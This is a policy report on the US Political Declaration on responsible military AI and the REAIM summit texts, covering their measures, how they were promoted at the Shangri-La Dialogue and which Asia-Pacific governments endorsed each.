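# The Shangri-La Dialogue and the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military AI

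## What do the Political Declaration and the REAIM texts ask of governments?

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the Political Declaration) sets out how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States launched it in The Hague on 16 February 2023, the last day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and issued a revised version that November. The REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began, have produced their own texts, starting with the 2023 Call to Action and the 2024 Blueprint for Action. Governments that endorse any of these documents state their political support but take on no legal obligation.

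Much of the Asia-Pacific's defence diplomacy takes place at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly meeting of defence ministers, officers and experts in the Singapore hotel of that name. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British think tank, runs it with generous backing from the Singapore government. According to IISS's *Shangri-La Dialogue 2014* (2014), the institute started the meeting in 2002 because the region's defence ministers needed a forum for talks. The Strategist's *The Shangri-La dialogues* (2023) reported that the 2023 meeting drew 34 government ministers and delegates from 54 nations, and that the institute counted 121 bilateral meetings on the side. The ministers give speeches, take questions in public and then meet in private. The meeting issues no final communiqué and does not require consensus, so a government can seek support for a text there but cannot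 have the meeting adopt it.

### The ten measures

The Declaration covers more than weapons. It defines AI as a machine's ability to do work that would normally take human intelligence, and autonomy as a spectrum on which a system operates without further human intervention after someone activates it. Autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, are one case among many. The fullest commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), also counts intelligence analysis, aids to battlefield decisions, and payroll, recruitment and promotion software as military AI. Only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration; Chris Jenks is a law professor who advises the US Army.

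The November 2023 version has ten measures, lettered A to J. Under Measure A, states should make sure that their armed forces adopt and implement the rest. Under Measure B, states should take steps "such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI within international law, particularly international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians. Steene and Jenks read these steps as also including training troops in the law of war or giving them a way to report violations. Under the same measure, states should also consider how AI might improve the protection of civilians.

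Under Measure C, senior officials oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence" applications. The American model is a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, which, with some exceptions, requires senior review of an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Declaration does not define "high-consequence", so each government decides for itself which applications qualify.

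Under measure D, states should take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias. Steene and Jenks defend the word "unintended" because some bias may be deliberate. For example, an army short of air defence officers may build a preference for them into software that screens candidates for promotion. They also defend "minimise", arguing that no one can eliminate unintended bias altogether.

Personnel should exercise "appropriate care" (measure E), and those who use an AI system or approve its use should be trained well enough to know what it can and cannot do (measure G). Measure G also mentions automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much and accepting its recommendations without checking them.

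The remaining four are more technical. Defence personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system (F). Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses (H), and states should test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service (I). If a system keeps learning after delivery, someone has to monitor whether its critical safety features still work. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways (J). According to Steene and Jenks, the tests and safeguards should be stricter when a failure would be worse.

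Little of this was new to the United States. The bias measure closely follows one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and NATO has a nearly identical principle. When the United States and many of its allies endorsed the measures, they were publicly repeating what they had already told their own forces to do. The measures added more for governments that had no such policy.

### An example: a navy buys a ship-tracking tool

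Suppose a navy buys an AI tool that combines radar, satellite images and the position signals that merchant ships broadcast. The tool flags vessels that have gone silent or left their usual route so that a patrol boat can check them. The Declaration applies to this tool even though it doesn't fire weapons. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), a journalist asked about this kind of work, known as maritime domain awareness. Dean, a senior arms control official, used it to explain defined uses, training and automation bias.

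On defined uses, he worried that countries would buy AI applications and have them "do something they were not specifically designed to do", risking mistakes and misinterpretation. Under measure H, the navy would therefore record the tool's job as flagging suspicious vessels in these waters for a crew to inspect. Passing the tool's output to a missile battery as a list of targets would be a different use. The navy would have to return to design and testing, its lawyers would need to conduct another review, and measure C would require senior officials to be involved.

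Testing under measure I is based on that defined use. A tool developed on container traffic in the North Sea may do badly with wooden fishing boats in a crowded strait during the monsoon. So the navy would test it in its own waters against ships whose identity it already knows, count the misses and false alarms, and repeat the exercise after each update. The Declaration sets no pass mark, so the navy must decide whether one false alarm in ten is acceptable.

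When a tool that has been right two hundred times in a row flags a trawler, a night-watch officer with automation bias sends the patrol boat without looking at the radar picture. Dean wanted users to be trained to recognize and resist this tendency. In practice, that might mean teaching the crew where the tool tends to fail and drilling them on cases in which it is wrong.

Measure F may be the hardest to meet for a navy that buys its software abroad. The navy's specialists need access to the data sources and documentation, which a vendor may regard as trade secrets, so the navy would have to secure that access in the contract.

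### What changed between February and November 2023

The first version listed twelve practices, which the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems printed in full in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Ten of them, reworded, became the ten measures in the new text. An eleventh, on continuing discussions among the endorsing states, moved to the list of commitments at the end, without its sentence about applying the practices to exports of military AI. The commitment to keep talking therefore remains, although Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, wrote that the revision abandoned it.

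The twelfth practice asked states to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The clause made headlines in February but had been removed by November. Many of the governments whose support the United States sought have no nuclear weapons and, according to Depp, did not want to legitimise such weapons by agreeing to limits on them. He does not name these governments. The deletion did not change American policy, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained the commitment and the United States had made a joint statement to the same effect with Britain and France. But the United States lost the chance to get a wider group of states to make the same commitment.

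Depp judged the other edits to be improvements or trivial. Some clearly are improvements, since the November text adds a mention of automation bias and asks that development methods be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable. But other edits give governments slightly more room, though none removes the substance of the text. In February, "appropriate care" included "appropriate levels of human judgment", words the November measure omits. The February text called on states to engineer their systems so that they could disengage or deactivate them, while the November text gives that ability as an example of a suitable safeguard. The November text still calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence applications, but no longer says "all" of them.

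In exchange, the United States gained other states' support. No other state had publicly endorsed the February version, but more than 50 had joined the declaration by the time Depp wrote in March 2024.

### How the REAIM texts differ

| | Political Declaration (November 2023) | Call to Action (February 2023) | Blueprint for Action (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | United States | Netherlands, with South Korea as co-host | South Korea, with co-hosts including the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya |
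| Who can join | States | States, companies, researchers, civil society | States; others may "support and associate" |
| Form | 10 measures, 6 commitments | 25 points | 20 points |
| On testing | States should test systems throughout their service life | Adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm | States commit to discussing test protocols |
| On nuclear weapons | Nothing | Nothing | Human control over decisions on their use |

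The REAIM Call to Action (2023) is mostly a list of things that its supporters recognise, stress or see a need for. Its firmest statement on conduct is that they "will work to ensure" that people remain responsible and accountable for decisions they make with the help of AI. In a typical passage, point 8 says that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly and may cause unintended harm if it adopts it too early. The text also asks states to draw up national strategies, train their people and share good practice. It does not contain the words "weapon" or "international humanitarian law". Its broad wording made it easy for states to join, and China did so.

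The United States aimed to define irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail", as quoted in *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the UN's disarmament research institute. The Declaration provides this detail on engineering. A procurement officer could turn measures F to J into a checklist, but could do very little with the REAIM Call to Action.

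The REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) falls between the two. According to ThePrint, South Korean officials said that it covers much of the same ground as the American text. One of its points acknowledges the Declaration by name. The Blueprint gives particular attention to certain uses, including AI-enabled weapons, decision aids for combat, and cyber and information operations. It also rules out passing responsibility to machines and calls for human involvement in the use of force, including measures on "human judgement and control". The Declaration's ten measures have no equivalent of that last point. However, the Declaration asks governments to test, while the Blueprint commits its supporters to more discussion of testing.

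The Seoul Blueprint restored the nuclear clause. Point 5 repeats the American sentence of February 2023 almost word for word and adds "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The addition seems meant to answer the objection that led to the clause being dropped a year earlier, since a state can now accept the limit without appearing to accept the weapons. China did not endorse the Blueprint, but in November 2024 it publicly agreed with the United States on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts.

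A third REAIM text, *Pathways to Action*, followed at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. It is meant to put the principles of the first two into practice. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

### Rules that nobody has to follow

None of these texts creates new legal obligations, and no outside body checks whether the governments that endorse them comply. The nearest thing to verification is the Declaration's commitment to "release appropriate information" on implementation, and each government decides what is appropriate. The audits under measure F are internal to the defence establishment, and Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the measure gives outsiders no right to inspect. The Call to Action and the Blueprint encourage states to exchange good practices, but they don't set up inspections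 either.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons made this complaint from the start. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, quotes an official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots who called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and saw it as an attempt to undermine a treaty. According to the note, a clear majority of states in the UN expert group on such weapons wanted a binding instrument, but the group's consensus rule let opponents, including the United States, block one. The United States held that humanitarian law already applies and that states need guidance on following it.

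The Declaration and the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons overlap less than the dispute over them suggests. In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Such a treaty would not cover the ship-tracking tool or most other military uses of AI. For those uses, the realistic alternative to a voluntary text was probably no international text. The critics have the stronger case on weapons that select their own targets, because there was a binding proposal for these and the Declaration gave governments something easier to support.

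The drafters' side does not dispute that the Declaration is weak as law. Steene and Jenks call it "an important first step, but still only a first step", and say it is meant to start a norm-building process in which states endorse it, compare what they do, help one another and refine the measures. Endorsing states began that process with a first plenary in March 2024, where they planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

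Depp, who favours the Declaration, saw the weak point in this plan. If only governments that already agree sign up, they are "simply writing down an existing norm" and no one changes their behaviour. The text would constrain anyone only once undecided states joined, and he looked for those in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

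## How were the texts promoted to Asia-Pacific governments?

In June 2024, General Timothy Haugh, the head of US Cyber Command, made the clearest public case for the Political Declaration at a Shangri-La Dialogue. He opened a special session on "AI, cyber defence and future warfare". Special sessions are roundtables on a single subject, separate from the plenaries where most defence ministers speak. According to the IISS (2024) summary of proceedings, Haugh presented the Declaration as a success that 55 nations had endorsed. That matches Dean's count a month earlier of "we and now 54 partners".

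Haugh contrasted the American commitment to responsible AI with the conduct of nations that use the technology to control their societies. He said countries adopting new technology should consider the values behind it. This probably appealed to allies, but it was a less obvious way to win over the undecided Southeast Asian governments Depp had in mind, since many countries in the region want to work with both Washington and Beijing. IISS also records no direct invitation to endorse the text.

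Lieutenant General Ahsan Gulrez, who ran the Joint Staff Headquarters of Pakistan's armed forces, spoke next. He described the risks that arise as smaller states, non-state groups and technology companies acquire AI, and asked what role humans would keep in operating lethal autonomous weapons. He wanted countries to agree on a rules-based framework covering regulation, transparency and accessibility. None of the Declaration's ten measures addresses access to the technology, which presumably concerns Pakistan more than the United States.

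Admiral Rob Bauer, who chaired NATO's Military Committee, said that modern war still involves trenches and artillery. He cited the war in Ukraine to argue for more cooperation on new technology, but worried about the unrestricted use of that technology while nuclear and conventional arms control was decaying.

Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, went furthest, calling on all states to conclude a new treaty regulating autonomous weapons by 2026. She said that these weapons were increasingly operating without human intervention and that AI was influencing the choice of targets in ways that exceed what a human mind can follow. The audience therefore heard about both the voluntary text and its main alternative in one session, the alternative being a binding treaty of the kind the United States had long resisted.

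In the IISS summary, none of the three responds to the Declaration itself. Not everyone in the audience seems to have remembered it either. BENS's *Highlights from the 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024), compiled by an American association of business executives interested in defence, covers the session in three points, which include the support for a treaty by 2026 but not the Declaration.

### The defence secretaries' speeches

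The American defence secretary speaks at a plenary, which usually draws a much larger audience and far more cameras than a special session. Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defence secretary, had a good opportunity to promote the declaration there in June 2023, when John Chipman, then head of IISS, asked him what part AI and other emerging technologies would play in deterring war in the region. Austin (2023), in *A Shared Vision for the Indo-Pacific*, answered in terms of acquiring technology. He talked about matching the budget to the strategy, telling industry what the Pentagon needed, and creating the post of chief digital and AI officer.

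He did not mention the Declaration in that answer or elsewhere in the session, although the United States had launched it less than four months earlier. This may be because no other government had publicly endorsed it yet.

That explanation no longer applied when Austin next spoke, in 2024, but the IISS summary of his speech and the questions that followed doesn't mention the Declaration either. The summary may have left out a passing remark, but probably not a main theme. It covers joint weapons production with Japan and India, maritime surveillance with the Philippines, and Austin's meeting with his Chinese counterpart. US Indo-Pacific Command (2024) reported that the day before the speech, Austin and Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, watched officials sign a memorandum between Singapore's defence ministry and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Defence technology was therefore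 on the American agenda in Singapore that weekend, and a special session covered the rules for using it.

The State Department did most of the visible promotion of the Declaration, away from the Dialogue. Little in the plenaries suggested that the Declaration was a priority for the Pentagon, though American officials may have pressed it in private. IISS arranged 91 bilateral meetings in 2024 and understood that many more took place without its help.

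### The REAIM consultation in Singapore

Three months before Haugh's session, Singapore hosted an event in a separate campaign. Its defence ministry held the first REAIM regional consultation for Asia with the Netherlands and South Korea on 26 and 27 February 2024. Defence and foreign affairs officials from 15 countries, including Singapore, took part, according to RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024). RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, organised the event with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva. RSIS's account lists no American host or organiser.

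The officials compared views and practices and looked for areas where they might cooperate. In the keynote, Brigadier-General Frederick Choo of the Singaporean defence ministry called for "an all-hands approach between nations, and within nations". The range of participants gave this general call some substance. Ng (2024) later recalled in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* that they included China, India and fellow members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

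China had endorsed the first REAIM text but not the Declaration, so the Dutch and South Koreans could invite it to continue a process it had already joined. Timing also helped them, because the consultation took place more than six months before the Seoul summit, early enough for officials to raise objections to whatever text the summit might produce. The United States was by then offering a finished document that governments could either endorse or not, and any influence over how its measures were applied would come afterwards.

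### The plenary in Washington and Dean's trip

The endorsing states planned their working groups at the March 2024 plenary in Washington. Dean called it the first of an annual series and said its purpose was an "ambitious work plan" for implementing the measures and helping members build the capacity to do so. He singled out Singapore, South Korea and Japan as "key, key partners" who had spoken well at the meeting. Singapore and South Korea were helping the American effort within weeks of running their own consultation, so they evidently did not regard the two as rivals.

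Dean then led a delegation to Singapore and Vietnam to discuss military AI, chemical weapons and nuclear arms control. In May, the U.S. State Department had him take questions from journalists across the region, which gave a fair indication of how well the Declaration would be received there.

He argued mainly that governments seldom get the chance to write the rules for a revolutionary technology before its use has settled, and said states "immediately understand" this. He also stressed that the Declaration suited countries at different stages of adopting AI. The endorsers came from every UN regional group, which he said was deliberate.

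A journalist in Kuala Lumpur asked how Washington decided which Indo-Pacific countries to approach first, and whether it took more interest in candidates for the second pillar of AUKUS, under which Australia, Britain and the United States develop advanced military technology together. Dean replied that the United States wanted wide participation and valued diverse perspectives, but he gave no order of priority and did not address AUKUS. The suspicion behind the question, that endorsing the declaration might help a country join a defence partnership with the United States, was reasonable, and Dean could have done more to dispel it.

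The reporter from Jakarta asked whether any ASEAN country had formally requested American help in adopting military AI, and which technologies Washington was focusing on for Southeast Asia. Dean did not say whether any had. He explained that the work on the Declaration was "normative in nature" and was not meant to build any specific technical capacity. He called its measures "meta rules" that apply to any system. An endorsing government could therefore expect help with legal reviews, training or testing, but not the AI systems themselves. This offered little to a defence ministry with few AI projects and even fewer AI specialists, although such a ministry might also need the most help when vendors approached it.

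Dean also promoted the nuclear commitment that the United States had removed from the Declaration. When a journalist in Sydney asked about human decisions in fast-moving attacks, Dean restated the commitment that only a human would decide to use nuclear weapons. He said a similar statement from China and Russia would be welcome, particularly among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The United States was now pursuing this commitment separately with the nuclear powers, while promoting the Declaration's measures to all countries.

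### Singapore's case at the Seoul summit

Singapore co-hosted the Seoul summit in September 2024. At a lunch for ministers there, Ng argued for early rules, much as Dean had, but he began with a failure his listeners knew at first hand. He asked what they would have done differently about the spread of digital technology over the past two decades. He suggested that most governments would have required social media companies to build in safeguards against misinformation. Governments had instead waited until business models depended on mass use without such safeguards, which made them very hard to impose.

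Ng thought military AI could go the same way, and that the consequences of a failure could be "catastrophic, devastating and even existential". To show how little time there was, he cited a forecast that the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, would grow by more than 30% a year to over $400 billion by 2030. He acknowledged an obstacle, which was that every country wants to get the most out of AI to gain an edge over its adversaries.

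Ng said that he and his co-hosts hoped the summit had helped to build a consensus on the Blueprint for Action, and he praised it for giving militaries "action-oriented guidelines", but he did not directly ask anyone to endorse it. He congratulated the first summit on winning the support of 57 countries, "including the US and China". He did not mention the Declaration, although Singapore had also endorsed it and had spoken at its plenary. Naming it would have reminded the audience that China had declined to join it, and the co-hosts still hoped to keep the US and China in the process.

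Haugh had contrasted responsible countries with others that use AI for control, whereas Ng described a temptation that all countries share, including his own. Ng's version was probably easier for an undecided government to accept, though China did not endorse the Blueprint either.

### The American change of tone in 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. That spring in Singapore, his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the United States had no interest in the "moralistic and preachy approach" of the past (Hegseth, 2025, *Remarks by Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth at the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue*). He told the delegates, "We are not here to pressure other countries to embrace or adopt policies", and gave climate change and cultural issues as examples of preaching. He did not mention the Declaration or AI in the speech.

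Hegseth discussed autonomous systems as things to build and supply. He promoted a consortium with American industry that would provide uncrewed aircraft and vessels to monitor Southeast Asian seas, and an alliance with India to produce autonomous systems. He also announced a project to develop standards for small drones across the Indo-Pacific. These standards concerned secure sources for components and resilient supply chains, and he did not say they would cover how armed forces should use the drones.

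A year earlier, Dean had used maritime surveillance to show why buyers of AI need defined uses and trained crews. Hegseth offered partners equipment for the same job without mentioning such rules. Some partners may have preferred this. The Jakarta journalist, after all, had asked about technology, and Dean had answered with norms. Hegseth's speech did not withdraw the Declaration or relax the Pentagon's own policies. But because the Declaration is not binding, it depends on the United States to keep asking others to join and apply it, and Hegseth, the most prominent US speaker in Asia, had just said that his country was not there to press policies on others.

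Singapore continued its efforts at the Seoul Defence Dialogue that September, where its speaker said that "autonomous does not mean unaccountable", according to its defence ministry, MINDEF (2025). The speaker also described a symposium on digital defence that had brought together 300 officials and experts from 31 countries, including the United States and China, to discuss cyber and information threats.

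### A summit without either power

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, after it had originally been planned for the second half of 2025. More than 1,500 people registered, and more than 80 delegations from countries and international organisations attended, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026). A Reuters report carried by ThePrint put the number of countries at 85. Only 35 of them endorsed *Pathways to Action* at the summit, and the United States and China were not among them.

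The number rose a little afterwards. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 endorsers three weeks later, and the official list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45, still well below the more than 60 countries that endorsed the Seoul text. The A Coruña declaration was also the first REAIM document that neither of the two powers endorsed. The United States had endorsed the earlier two.

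The Reuters report quotes no American official on the reason for the refusal, but it cites several delegates who said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The official list gives this some support, since well over half the names on it are European, but Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection, are absent. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process, gave another explanation, that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government sees the case for restraint but fears being the only one to practise it.

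Afina's explanation is more troubling for the organisers than a transatlantic quarrel, which may pass. Spain had set out to turn agreed principles into practical measures. If governments drop out as soon as a text becomes practical, the next summit will have the same problem.

There may not be a fourth REAIM summit. RSIS noted that no one had announced one as of late February 2026. In its September 2025 report, the Global Commission on REAIM recommended a permanent mechanism for dialogue, but the A Coruña text did not include one, so the process still depends on a government volunteering to host. RSIS argued that REAIM could survive without the two powers because the Netherlands and South Korea, both middle powers, had started it and could sustain it.

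Those two governments had opened a second route through the UN, which reaches governments that never sent anyone to a REAIM summit. They sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and the second called for a three-day exchange among states in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. The Revista Española de Defensa (2026), the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, reported a formal call at A Coruña to bring the summit's conclusions into UN debates.

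### AI at the 2026 Dialogue

When the Shangri-La Dialogue met again at the end of May 2026, AI preoccupied participants at every session, according to Mothership (2026), a Singaporean news site. Helsing, a German company that makes military AI, was among the sponsors, as the American firm Palantir had been in the two previous years. TNW's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reported that a panel on strategic stability, a topic that normally means nuclear weapons and missile defence, spent most of its time on AI. The meeting produced no new agreement on military AI.

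By contrast, Hegseth (2026) again mentioned neither AI nor the Declaration in the American plenary speech, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue*. He called for "more combat power" rather than "more conferences", wanted allies to spend 3.5% of national income on defence, and said that rules "are not worth the paper they are written on" without hard power behind them.

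Outside the hall, however, Hegseth told The Daily Signal (*Inside War Secretary Pete Hegseth's Trip to Singapore*) that the United States and China had agreed in Beijing, where their presidents had met two weeks earlier, to keep talking about guardrails for AI. So the administration had not given up on limits, but it was discussing them with China, the government that mattered most to it, and not with the countries Dean had courted.

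Two years after an American general asked a Singapore audience to think about responsible military AI, Singapore's new defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, argued for the wider group in a plenary on 31 May. He said countries could not be "held hostage by the lowest common denominator" while technology moved so quickly, and should form "coalitions of the able and willing" alongside the established institutions. The Straits Times' *Chan Chun Sing calls for more partnerships with like-minded countries* reported that he named AI as a field where such groups could build trust, and pointed to Singapore's work with the Netherlands.

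## Which Asia-Pacific governments endorsed which text?

Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore endorsed all four texts. China, Malaysia and Mongolia endorsed the Call to Action, Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, and New Zealand endorsed only the Political Declaration.

| | Call to Action (2023) | Political Declaration (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | A Coruña text (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
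| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Zealand | No | Yes, from 2024 | No | No |
| Pakistan | No | Not in 2023, then unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | No | Not in 2023, then unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Malaysia | Yes | Not in 2023, then unknown | Unknown | No |
| Mongolia | Yes | Not in 2023, then unknown | Unknown | No |
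| Indonesia | No | Not in 2023, then unknown | Unknown | No |
| Thailand | No | Not in 2023, then unknown | Unknown | No |
| Vietnam | No | Not in 2023, then unknown | Unknown | No |
| India | No | Not in 2023, then unknown | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pacific island states | None | None in 2023, then unknown | Unknown | None |

The columns for the Call to Action and the A Coruña text are based on complete official lists. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57 endorsers of the Call to Action, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 for the A Coruña text. The column for the Declaration is based on the State Department's notice of 13 November 2023, also titled *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It lists only the original endorsers, so a country missing from it may have joined later.

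The Blueprint column has the weakest sourcing. South Korea's foreign ministry named Japan, Pakistan and South Korea among the endorsers, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Singapore announced its own endorsement, and *International Guidelines for Military AI* names Australia, citing Reuters. India and China attended the summit but declined to endorse the Blueprint. These sources don't show whether the countries marked unknown endorsed it.

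No Pacific island state is on any of the three official lists, but some took up the issue of autonomous weapons at the UN. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that Nauru and Kiribati backed a September 2025 statement calling for progress towards negotiations on these weapons, and that Kiribati and Tonga co-sponsored that year's General Assembly resolution on them.

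### Counting the Declaration's endorsers

In November 2023 the State Department counted 45 endorsing countries besides the United States, or 46 in all. In January 2024 a senior Pentagon policymaker counted 51, "including the United States", in a DefenseScoop article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Akin Gump reported 54 by the plenary of 19 and 20 March. Dean in May and Haugh in June both counted 55.

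The increase from 54 to 55 may not represent a new endorsement. In his U.S. State Department briefing, Dean used 54 both for the partners who had joined the United States and for the endorsing states at the plenary. If the March figure left out the United States, the total was already 55. Attendance figures can also confuse the count, because 161 people from 60 countries came to the plenary, and at least five of those countries had not endorsed the text.

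In October 2024 Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defense secretary, spoke of "almost 60 nations". The latest dated total is 58 endorsing states at the end of December 2024, given in Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

The Declaration gained 12 or 13 countries in just over a year, depending on whether the count of 58 includes the United States. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024) used archived web pages to identify Ukraine, Panama, Ethiopia, Israel and New Zealand as some of the newcomers. Bahrain was presumably another, since it agreed to help chair a working group. Of these six, only New Zealand is in the Asia-Pacific. The remaining six or seven could include others from the region, but probably not many.

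The number of countries endorsing the Blueprint also rose, from 61 on the day to the 63 that Palayer and Bruun give. Counts of the countries that did not endorse it are less exact. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) gives 30, but it also reports that 96 countries attended and 61 signed, which leaves 35.

### How far alliances explain the pattern

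Wang notes in *US-led AI declaration* that the United States made its November 2023 announcement while hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco. Only five of the forum's other 20 members were on the list of endorsers: Canada and the four Asia-Pacific governments that later endorsed every text.

Three of those four, Australia, Japan and South Korea, are American treaty allies. They had already joined the United States, Britain and Canada in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons, based on existing humanitarian law, to the UN expert group in March 2023, less than three weeks after the Declaration's launch. Paul Robards, an Australian defence official, told DefenseScoop that signing up was part of "building trust with our partners and allies".

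Singapore, which is not a treaty ally, gave a different reason for endorsing the Blueprint. *Dr Ng* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, quotes Ng as saying it was "aligned to our national and defence sector blueprint". He had not asked for endorsements in his lunch speech in Seoul, but the ministry also quotes him encouraging everyone there to endorse the text.

Alliance with the United States is a weaker explanation for other governments' choices. The Philippines and Thailand are also treaty allies, but neither was in the November 2023 group. The only text the Philippines is known to have endorsed is the A Coruña text, which the United States refused to endorse.

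South Korea, a founder of REAIM, backed the A Coruña text, although reports conflicted on this. It is on the Spanish ministry's list, and Digital Pakistan's *US and China reject AI warfare rules at summit* names it among the main supporters. The ministry's list is undated, so it cannot show whether South Korea was one of the first 35 supporters or joined in the following weeks, but Digital Pakistan's account suggests it was one of the first 35.

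South Korea, Japan and Australia stayed with REAIM after the United States left. Two months earlier, South Korea and Australia had also disagreed with the United States at the UN over the second Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI. Australia co-sponsored the resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against it.

### New Zealand: the American text only

New Zealand endorsed the Declaration in early 2024. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, its foreign ministry (MFAT) calls such voluntary initiatives useful for sharing good practice and building norms, but regards them as interim steps towards binding rules on autonomous weapons. New Zealand endorsed neither the Call to Action nor the Blueprint, although its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) endorsed both, as Pennington (2025) reported for the broadcaster RNZ.

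Toby Walsh, an Australian professor and the only member of the Global Commission on REAIM from Oceania, had urged New Zealand diplomats to press their government to do more. He called its failure to do more "surprising and disappointing" and said that signing up was "not a great ask". New Zealand had sent one person to the summits, while Australia had sent about half a dozen. Phil Twyford, a former disarmament minister and the opposition Labour Party's disarmament spokesperson, accused the government of not pushing back against big powers that wanted no rules for military AI.

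Both men could point to other signs of retreat. The governing coalition had not appointed a disarmament minister. An expert group on autonomous weapons, set up in 2022, had stopped work after a few meetings. RNZ's *Defence Force at global summit to come up with a blueprint* (2024) reported that the group had been the only independent one advising the government on the subject. The foreign ministry describes the group's meetings as "currently paused".

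Todd McClay, New Zealand's associate foreign minister, replied that "New Zealand's voice is clear." The government argued that initiatives on military AI had multiplied, so it was concentrating on the UN and the Declaration. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), the government's submission to the UN, adds that the country had taken part in the REAIM summits.

This defence is stronger for the Blueprint than for the Call to Action, because when the Call to Action was issued in February 2023, few such initiatives existed and New Zealand had not yet joined the Declaration. Labour was also in office then, which weakens Twyford's complaint about the Call to Action but not about the Blueprint.

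The government's reply also doesn't explain why New Zealand preferred the American text. The UN submission calls human control over nuclear weapons essential until states eliminate them. The Blueprint takes almost exactly that position, while the Declaration had dropped its nuclear clause before New Zealand joined. Military cooperation is a more likely explanation. The submission says that the defence force wants to keep its AI compatible with its partners' systems, and when the cabinet committed to international rules in 2021, it also allowed for the force to keep up with American and Australian advances. The government has not given this as its reason.

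The critics also disagree about where New Zealand should put its effort. Walsh considers the UN ineffective because a few states can block any move. Twyford, whose view is closer to the government's, thinks the UN is the right place to begin because willing states can later take the subject to a separate treaty that others cannot veto, as they did with landmines in the 1990s.

### Pakistan and India

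Pakistan did not endorse the Call to Action, but it endorsed both later REAIM texts even though it wants binding law. In May 2024 it gave the UN expert group its proposed elements for a legal instrument on autonomous weapons. Along with New Zealand and others, it argued for keeping such weapons away from areas where civilians are present and for designing them to attack only objects rather than people.

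Pakistan also holds that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgement over these weapons. American officials call control and judgement useful guidance for complying with the law, but not a legal requirement. The Blueprint, unlike the Declaration, calls for measures on both control and judgement, so it was easier for Pakistan to support. This is an inference from Pakistan's positions at the UN, because Pakistan does not seem to have publicly explained its endorsement.

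Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint even though China, its close partner, rejected it. Pakistan also differed from India, which attended the Seoul summit without endorsing the Blueprint and opposes negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues, India also had reservations in the UN expert group about making "context-appropriate human control and judgment" the standard, partly because it was unclear whether control was required at every stage, from design to use.

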